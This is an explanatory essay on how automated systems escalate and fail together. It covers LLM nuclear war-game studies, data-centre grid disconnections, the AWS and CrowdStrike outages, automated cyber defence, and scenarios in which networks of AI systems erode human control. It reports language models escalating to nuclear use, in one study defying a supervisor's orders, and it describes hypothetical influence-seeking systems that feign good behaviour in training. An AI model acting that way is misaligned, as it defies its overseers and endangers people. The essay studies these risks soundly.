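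A paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty under which states would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon on both sides would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. An aggressor might take what it wanted without triggering these limits, and a defender might lose ground while they applied. The paper acknowledges both risks but argues that they are worth accepting to stop a skirmish becoming a war.

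A government facing invasion might not agree. It would also have to trust that the enemy's weapons contained the same breaker. An enemy that learned how to trip the breaker could switch off the government's defences. Inspectors could not settle the matter by examining the software, at least if it included an advanced AI model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for verifying whether such a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

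A state can take the more modest step of reacting less strongly, which needs no treaty. In the table above, the spiral ends when side A reduces its reaction strength from 1.2 to 0.8, even though side B changes nothing, but hostility fades very slowly. A rival might also see the milder response as weakness. Marwala's "deliberate friction" has a similar purpose. He would limit how far programs can update themselves without human oversight and involve people in the most important decisions.

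### War games and crisis simulations

No real flash war has happened, so researchers have simulated crises. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which human players faced a near-future conflict in East Asia where both sides had autonomous forces. RAND reported that the speed of those forces led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines seemed worse than people at recognising signals meant to calm a crisis. But this was a small exploratory exercise with imagined machines, so it mostly recorded what experts expected such machines to do.

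Language models let researchers put the programs themselves in charge. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages freely and choose up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the simulation with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

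All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common, but Rivera and colleagues found that escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reported similar behaviour in 12 newer ones, including nuclear strikes that defied a supervisor's orders.

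Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

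At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of a full nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

The results also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. We would expect something like this from Richardson's condition, because it depends on how both sides react.

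GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other two models, which learned to put pressure on it because doing so was safe. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more restrained than it was, although Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so their effect is hard to isolate.

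In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used far more data and a much simpler task. They asked eight models to choose one course of action in each of 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

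The same model often contradicted itself, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate in three models. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. These experiments measure a single reaction, though, and a model that seems mild in one answer could still take part in an escalating exchange over many turns.

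### Are the simulations realistic?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore nearly always lose territory, so it is less surprising that none ever did. Real leaders can also lose by escalating, even when they gain territory.

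Payne also added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war, and they only ever made actions more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, counts 46 accidents and criticises Payne's totals for mixing them with the models' own choices. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament, twice because of accidents. Some of Payne's footnotes describe those two outcomes as GPT-5.2's choice, but he states clearly in the main text that they were not. The criticism is fair, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other before the accidents.

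A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that an AI player's goal strongly affects whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the players' goals or their freedom to describe their own moves explains why the results differ from Payne's.

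Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts instead. Public writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models do not learn from them. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models show how models behave but very little about how people would fight. A June 2026 war game on the defence of the Arctic suggests the same. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found that AI adversaries can behave too rationally and leave out leaders' psychology and political volatility.

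These are good reasons not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast of war between governments, but they are less reassuring about machines. If the escalation comes from the goal the models were given, a military would still have to give its systems goals, and winning a dispute is a likely one. If it comes from the training texts, systems built on similar models would share the tendency. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount, so running the simulation more times would not expose the bias.

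### The case for fast defences and human command

Speed can also make a crisis safer. A government that trusts its defences to stop a first attack has less reason to strike early and more time to find out whether the attack was real. Some missiles arrive too quickly for people to react, so only an automatic defence can stop them. A system that only destroys incoming missiles also adds little to an escalating spiral, because it gives the other side nothing new to respond to. The danger rises if the system can also strike back at the attacker. Keeping the automatic part of a force purely defensive would allow it to be fast without a high reaction strength, although the Patriot shootdowns show that even a defensive system can kill the wrong people.

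Governments also have selfish reasons to keep command. Leaders use force to get something, and they can't bargain for it if their machines are running the war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

However, states also have an incentive to give up some control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system stands behind it, because leaders would find it harder to back down. This might appeal to a state that wanted to deter a stronger enemy.

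Most of the documented military uses of AI in 2026 are advisory. Payne lists logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and the Arctic war game used AI to play the adversary. None of these gives a program authority to fire. The pledges on nuclear weapons would not cover these uses, because the pledges concern only the final decision, not who prepares the assessments and options that leaders choose from.

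Systems that only advise can still leave people with little control over decisions. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a target, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine every target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, a person approved each strike but had time to check almost nothing.

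## Since 2016: automatic protection of computer networks and power grids

Power grids and computer networks rely on automatic protection because some faults do damage in less time than a person needs to read an alarm. A relay disconnects a short-circuited line, a battery takes over when the voltage drops, and security software blocks a program that behaves like a virus. Each device protects only its own part of the system, so several responses that are reasonable individually can do harm together. This can happen even though the devices' owners are not enemies, unlike the two sides in an escalation spiral.

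### Northern Virginia: a repair attempt that looked like three warnings

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed and short-circuited a line in Northern Virginia. Data centres' demand on the grid then fell by about 1,500 megawatts. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains how this happened in its *Incident Review*. Press reports said about 60 data centres were involved, though NERC gives no count.

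The line's protection cut the power at once and then tried to switch the line back on. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a branch touching a wire, so reconnecting the line often restores service within seconds. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

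| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt |

Data centres have batteries for such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But because the batteries do not last long and a series of dips could mean worse is coming, some data centres counted the dips. Typically, three within a minute moved the whole site to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. In its slides, NERC (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

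Both safeguards had worked as their owners intended. If the line's controls had waited more than a minute before the second and third attempts, counters set to three dips in a minute would not have reached three. NERC now advises grid operators to consider data centres when they set these delays. However, longer delays may leave customers on a line with a brief fault without power for longer.

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When demand drops suddenly, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or set off more disconnections. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for losing this much demand at once. The harm this time was slight. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

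A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the regional grid, one line failed and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent of its demand, which is slightly less than the sum of the two figures.

The second wave was 37 per cent of the size of the first, which corresponds to a branching ratio of about 0.37. The cascade died out, and operators brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes. The ratio depends on how many data centres share the area and how their owners set the equipment, so it could rise as companies build more data centres.

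Engineers disagree about what is wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. He says that nobody had coordinated the data centres' settings with the grid's, and that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. His account fits 2024 well, because the counters reacted to the grid's own repair attempts. In 2026 a single line failure was enough to disconnect the sites, which makes Bernabeu's complaint more convincing.

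Savalia also notes that switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing power to its computers is extremely expensive. An owner who considers only one building therefore has little reason to stay connected to the grid. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. PJM says these will not cover how severe a dip data centres must tolerate, and it expects requirements on that in 2027.

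### Amazon: automations that undid each other's work

Safeguards can also conflict inside one company. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business lost the internet address of a major database service in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the cause.

Computers find the database through DNS, the internet's address directory. One Amazon program regularly produced a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and three others, called Enactors, applied the plans. The Enactors worked independently so that the failure of one would not stop the others.

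The order of events here is from Amazon's account, but the plan numbers are invented. Enactor A correctly finds that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it, but is delayed. Meanwhile, Enactor B applies plan 110 and begins deleting plans that are many versions old. Enactor A, relying on a check that is now out of date, then reaches the database's address and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Enactor B deletes plan 100 as obsolete. Because plan 100 is now in use, deleting it leaves the database with no address.

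This also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the problem and restored the addresses 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began.

Other services that depended on the database then had trouble recovering. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew its contact with a large number of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, which added work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

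In the morning, an automatic health check began to mark working servers as faulty because their network settings had not yet arrived. Servers dropped out of service, came back when they passed the next check, and dropped out again. This overloaded the health checks, and another safeguard responded by removing more working capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not restore the missing capacity until 9:36, when they switched that safeguard off. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

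Amazon turned off the address automation worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It also said it would add a "velocity control" to its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, to limit how much capacity each one can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit helps even when a health check is wrong for a reason nobody has foreseen.

### CrowdStrike: one mistake on 8.5 million machines

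A backup may not help in a common-mode failure, in which parts fail together because of a shared cause. Suppose two servers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 day in 10,000. If a tenth of each server's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad update that reaches both, they fail together on about 11 days in 10,000. A third server with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause disables all three.

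The best-known example involved CrowdStrike, an American security company whose software runs deep inside the Windows operating system so that it can stop attacks early. The company frequently sent the software small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made computers crash.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of file listed 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st field. The new file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a field that did not exist. An automatic check had approved the file because the check also assumed that there would be 21 fields.

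CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran essential services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that flights were grounded, broadcasters went off air, and customers could not reach healthcare or banking services.

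Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

Before the failure, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, but not the small files it used to respond quickly to new threats. It later introduced stages for those files too. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited two hours, withdrawing it after 78 minutes would have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. But staff might have taken longer to notice so few crashes. Staged release also leaves most customers unprotected against a new attack for longer, so the right delay depends on how fast attackers move.

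### Automated cyber defence from 2016 to 2026

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas for machines that defended computers without human help. Seven systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. A team lost points if a repair slowed its service or took it offline. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last in a competition against human teams.

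In DARPA's next contest, which ended in August 2025, the competing systems used AI models to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

By 2026 security writers were calling for AI agents to defend live networks. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take such agents "off the leash" because they can detect and remedy threats at machine speed. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* recommends that defenders divide their work among agents that find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. OpenAI's agents had shown in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, that groups of agents could break into a real company. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the British government's AI Security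 Institute, also argues that AI could bring large gains in strengthening systems and detecting threats.

Speed is a good reason to automate the response to an intrusion already under way. If the number of computers an attacker controls doubles every 5 minutes, a response that takes 20 minutes to approve has to deal with 16 times as many. Speed is a weaker reason to automate the repair of flaws in advance, the task DARPA's contests tested most directly, because a person can often check a repair before it goes live.

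The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more cautious. Its September 2026 article *One does not simply defend agentically* argued that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, although they can still do a lot with it. The article quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether he can exploit a flaw and avoid detection.

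A defender usually needs other people's consent as well. An attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's server may lose only his access to it, but a defender whose agent does the same interrupts patients' care. The defender must therefore agree in advance with the hospital's managers on what the agent may switch off, and a faster agent does not make that agreement easier to reach.

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on protecting organisations from attacks built with AI agents. The NCSC accepts that attacks are getting faster, but if most of the weaknesses are familiar, organisations can fix many of them beforehand and will have fewer emergencies in which an agent must act alone.

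### Authority by reversibility and reach

A company can let its defensive software act alone when a mistake would be easy to reverse and would affect few people, while requiring a person's approval for everything else.

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has software that can cut one laptop off from the network or disable every employee's account. Getting approval for either action takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer always judges correctly whether an alarm is real. Requiring approval therefore prevents every false alarm from doing harm, but it gives a real attacker 20 more minutes. All figures are invented.

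| | Isolate one laptop | Disable all accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected | 1 | 5,000 |
| Working hours each loses in a false alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Total cost of a false alarm | 1 hour | 10,000 hours |
| Cost of waiting 20 minutes in a real attack | 200 hours | 4,000 hours |
| How often alarms must be right to justify acting alone | More than 0.5% | More than 71% |

The last row comes from comparing the two costs. If F is the cost of a false alarm and D is the cost of delay in a real attack, acting alone is better when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds

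F ÷ (F + D)

For the laptop this is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%, so the software should act alone even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. For the accounts it is 10,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 71%, so a person should approve that step if half of all alarms are false.

If the alarms were right 90 per cent of the time, the formula would also favour disabling all the accounts automatically. A company that isolates laptops every week can count how many of those alarms were false, but it has probably never disabled every account, so the 90 per cent would be a guess. The two-hour recovery time might also be a guess, because the staff who could reverse the mistake would be locked out of their own accounts.

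Small actions can also add up, as they did when each data centre in Virginia disconnected only itself. Software with permission to isolate any one laptop could isolate all 5,000, one at a time. The company therefore needs a limit on the total, perhaps ten laptops an hour, beyond which the software would need a person's approval. Amazon's velocity control works on the same principle. The drawback is that during a real attack on hundreds of laptops, the software would soon reach the limit and have to wait for a person before isolating more.

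The company also has to consider whether it can reverse an action's consequences. CrowdStrike could recall its file but could not restart its customers' computers. Attackers can also set off false alarms to make the software isolate the security team's own laptops.

### The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large American systems failed within a few days. On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours, after faults spread through 17 of its 22 main control centres. Microsoft's email service had a major outage that week, and JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems the following Monday.

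That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News that "super intelligence" might be responsible. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that he was repeating the theory of an expert he did not name and gave no technical evidence. According to the theory, AI programs that write and repair their own code were triggering changes that older systems could not handle. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026), in Fortune, made this second-hand speculation sound like an official admission.

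The companies and investigators described ordinary faults. Walker (2026) reported in the Axios article *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages appeared unrelated and that there was so far no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft said a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity had together overwhelmed its servers during recovery. Users had sent the monitoring site Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, when five is typical.

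The FAA's failure took longer to explain. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, its network contractor, L3Harris, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible. Replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse, and messages overloaded the network. The transportation secretary had earlier described about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds.

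L3Harris had installed the router at the centre of the inquiry, so it had an interest in blaming the equipment. The router maker's parent company had said earlier that, as far as it knew, its equipment was working as configured. Neither company's reported account involves an AI system.

A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. Searching for a rogue AI would not have fixed incompatible routers or given Microsoft more server capacity. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Axios that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades.

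AI may still have contributed indirectly. Walker reports that organisations are hurrying to repair old software before attackers can use AI to find its flaws, and hurried changes can cause outages. AI also helps programmers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, warned that companies are cutting the cross-checks and stress tests that would catch such mistakes. None of the published explanations shows that AI-written code caused any of the November failures, but company statements made within days of an outage rarely establish how the faulty code was written.

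## Since 2019: the argument that fast networks of machines could end human control

After the market crashes and network outages of the past four decades, people repaired most of the damage within hours or weeks. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that networks of AI systems could fail in a way that nobody can repair, even if no single machine tries to take over.

### From one powerful machine to whole systems

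In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways that AI could lead to catastrophe. He thought failure would probably differ from the usual scenario in earlier writing, in which one very capable system surprises its makers and then overpowers everyone else.

One scenario begins with goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use software to reduce reported crime, and the software might do this by discouraging reports, because that is easier than preventing crime. People can correct such measures for a while. As the systems grow more complex, people have to automate the corrections too, and human intentions gradually stop affecting the result. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and did not expect a clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong.

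The other scenario ends abruptly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems would behave well in training to gain it. They would stay useful for as long as that gained them influence. Then a war, a disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. The disruption puts other systems in conditions they never met in training, so they fail too. Recovery would be harder than after an ordinary accident, because people would face capable systems that they probably could not remove.

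### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a story that does not depend on a machine seeking influence. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

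In the story, competition to produce more plays the part of the restaurant:

1. Developers release software that studies a company's finances and communications and recommends decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff.
2. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, trade increasingly with one another. With robotic manufacturers they form a "production web" that can run without outside suppliers.
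4. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous payments.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that they would have audited.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
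7. People finally agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until people can no longer live.

Critch retold the story with different actors taking the steps. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Governments could then shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

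A faster version takes about two years. Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150. Later that year they build free homes and give existing homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. In the second year they build factories that each build five more factories a day. The number of factories would multiply by six every day, so one would become about 60 million in ten days if materials lasted.

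All the versions end the same way, but Critch wrote them all, so their agreement is not evidence that the outcome is likely. They do show why replacing one badly behaved company might not help, since a competitor could take over its role.

### Three papers from 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, where agents fail to achieve something they all want; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at others' expense. Its case studies include collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. It also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely, including network effects and selection pressures.

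*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control slowly. It says economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages account for about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because wealth buys political influence.

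In December 2025 Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in *Distributional AGI Safety* whether a network of agents could become generally intelligent before any of its members did. They call such a network a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone: one finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. With enough skills in the network, the same division of labour might cover nearly everything people can do.

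Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork of agents, so it might go unrecognised at first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable, busy connections between agents. A patchwork could also emerge suddenly if someone introduced a program better at assigning tasks to the right agents.

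### The argument as five premises

These works differ in many details, but an argument about fast systems can draw on all of them:

1. Speed pays, so organisations automate their decisions.
2. Competition removes the slower checks that people perform.
3. The automated systems interact and produce results that nobody chose.
4. People notice too late to prevent the harm.
5. The result cannot be undone.

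The conclusion is only as likely as all five premises being true together. To use invented numbers, if each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If irreversibility has a chance of only 10 per cent and each of the others 90 per cent, the conclusion's chance falls to about 7 per cent. The five premises do not in fact have equal support.

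### Speed and the loss of slower checks

Speed is a clear advantage where the first to act gets the reward, as in share trading, or where delay lets an attacker in. It helps much less where the work has to wait for crops to grow or concrete to set. AI Impacts lists the objection that AI may not speed up events much more than other technologies have. It also notes that the argument from speed seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, and may not help identify which of them deserve worry. The same argument would have counted against the telegraph, so singling out AI requires a further reason.

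Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to decide when and how to use them. Someone with a calculator, for example, still has to know which sums are worth doing. AI may take over that judgement too, leaving people with no obvious place in the process.

Competition puts pressure on companies to reduce human checks. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies that delegate more. But a rule that binds every competitor removes most of this disadvantage. The American rule that brokers must check share orders before they reach the market does this. Critch himself cites research showing that industries sometimes compete to raise safety standards.

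Failures have also prompted new checks, such as the circuit breakers introduced after the market crashes of 1987 and 2010. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A series of alarming accidents might interrupt that progress.

Checks are harder to protect when the competitors are countries, since no regulator stands above them. In the discussion of Critch's post, one participant argued that a few powers control most of the world's computing industry, are willing to regulate companies over much smaller dangers, and have so far avoided nuclear war. The participant thought that so small a group could bargain, and that its members were rich enough to accept some delay. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that rival cultures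 would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by a single system.

### Results nobody chose

The historical evidence is strongest for the premise that automated systems can cause harm nobody intended. Automatic responses produced a market crash in 1987 and disturbed Virginia's grid in 2024, although neither the portfolio insurers nor the data centre operators whose systems responded wanted those results.

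Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how AI agents could do something similar in electricity trading. This is a scenario, which they built from earlier research, and not something they observed in a market. It has four steps:

1. A favourable forecast for renewable power appears, and several programs that read the news treat it as a signal to buy.
2. Their orders raise the price slightly.
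3. Other programs, and some people, follow trends. They see the price rising and buy too.
4. Industry news sites report the rise. The programs that read the news take this as another favourable signal, and the loop starts again.

The price moves further and further from what electricity costs to produce. Eventually a power station fails or some traders take their profits, and the price collapses.

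The opening step is odd, because a forecast of plentiful wind would normally make electricity cheaper. A rumour of a shortage would be a more plausible trigger, and the later steps would work the same way. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that mature trading agents would not follow a price upwards for ever. They also describe agents that trade against the trend, which would slow it down. Whether the loop grows depends on the balance between agents that follow the trend and agents that trade against it. The branching ratio expresses this balance, and nobody has measured it for AI agents in an electricity market.

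The cited evidence of herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and the Covid-19 pandemic makes the loop more believable, but it is a weak guide to how AI agents in particular would behave. Even if everything happened as described, people could cancel trades and suspend the market. The scenario supports the claim that interactions can have unwanted results, but it does not strengthen the claim about permanence.

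### Noticing too late

People often notice fast failures quickly. Knight Capital's staff did in 2012, but they were still too late to prevent heavy losses.

In the slower stories, nothing looks wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. A government that watched only economic growth would consider this a success. Christiano adds that successful safety work could hide the danger. If engineers catch every small failure early, the public may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade people to pay for stronger protection.

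People are often too late to prevent the first losses, but those losses are usually survivable. The catastrophic conclusion follows only if people are too late to recover at all, which depends less on when they notice the problem than on what they can still do about it.

### Would loyal machines warn their owners?

Christiano disputed Critch's account of the production web. In the discussion after the post, he asked why companies would stop serving their shareholders if every machine in them was aligned, meaning that it did what its owners wanted. An aligned chief executive program could tell the board where events were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as other programs put into building factories. In his view, a program that kept the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wanted was a textbook case of misalignment.

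Critch replied that boards might knowingly give up their protection. In his scenario, the program at first meets the board regularly and accepts corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without them. The program warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

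He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because small imperfections compound. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. If each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners care about, about 90 per cent remains after 1,000 decisions and almost nothing after 100,000. A board that corrected the program every 1,000 decisions could keep the loss small, which is why losing the meetings matters so much. However, the calculation assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. A program that checked its own work against the owners' wishes would correct many of them.

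Another part of the dispute was about cost. Christiano thought that looking after people would take so small a share of a rich economy that companies which did so would lose ground very slowly. He imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of income while others save 99 per cent, and estimated that the investor's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to saving, the loss is smaller still:

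share kept = G^(s/S − 1)

Here G is how many times richer the others become, s is the investor's saving rate and S is everyone else's. With G at 10,000 and S at 99 per cent, the results are:

| Investor's saving rate | Share of original position kept |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano's argument holds if providing for human welfare reduces the growth rate by a few per cent, but fails if keeping people in charge halves it. That could happen where people are much slower than the machines they supervise. Aligned machines would ease this problem, because owners who trusted them would not need to approve every decision. Chin and colleagues similarly suggest that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems that provide them.

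Another objection in the discussion was that loyal machines could still be bad at judging a rival. Leaders might trust them to manage a military crisis, and the machines might then commit both sides to automatic retaliation. The participant who had defended governments found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably give such power to programs so bad at forecasting.

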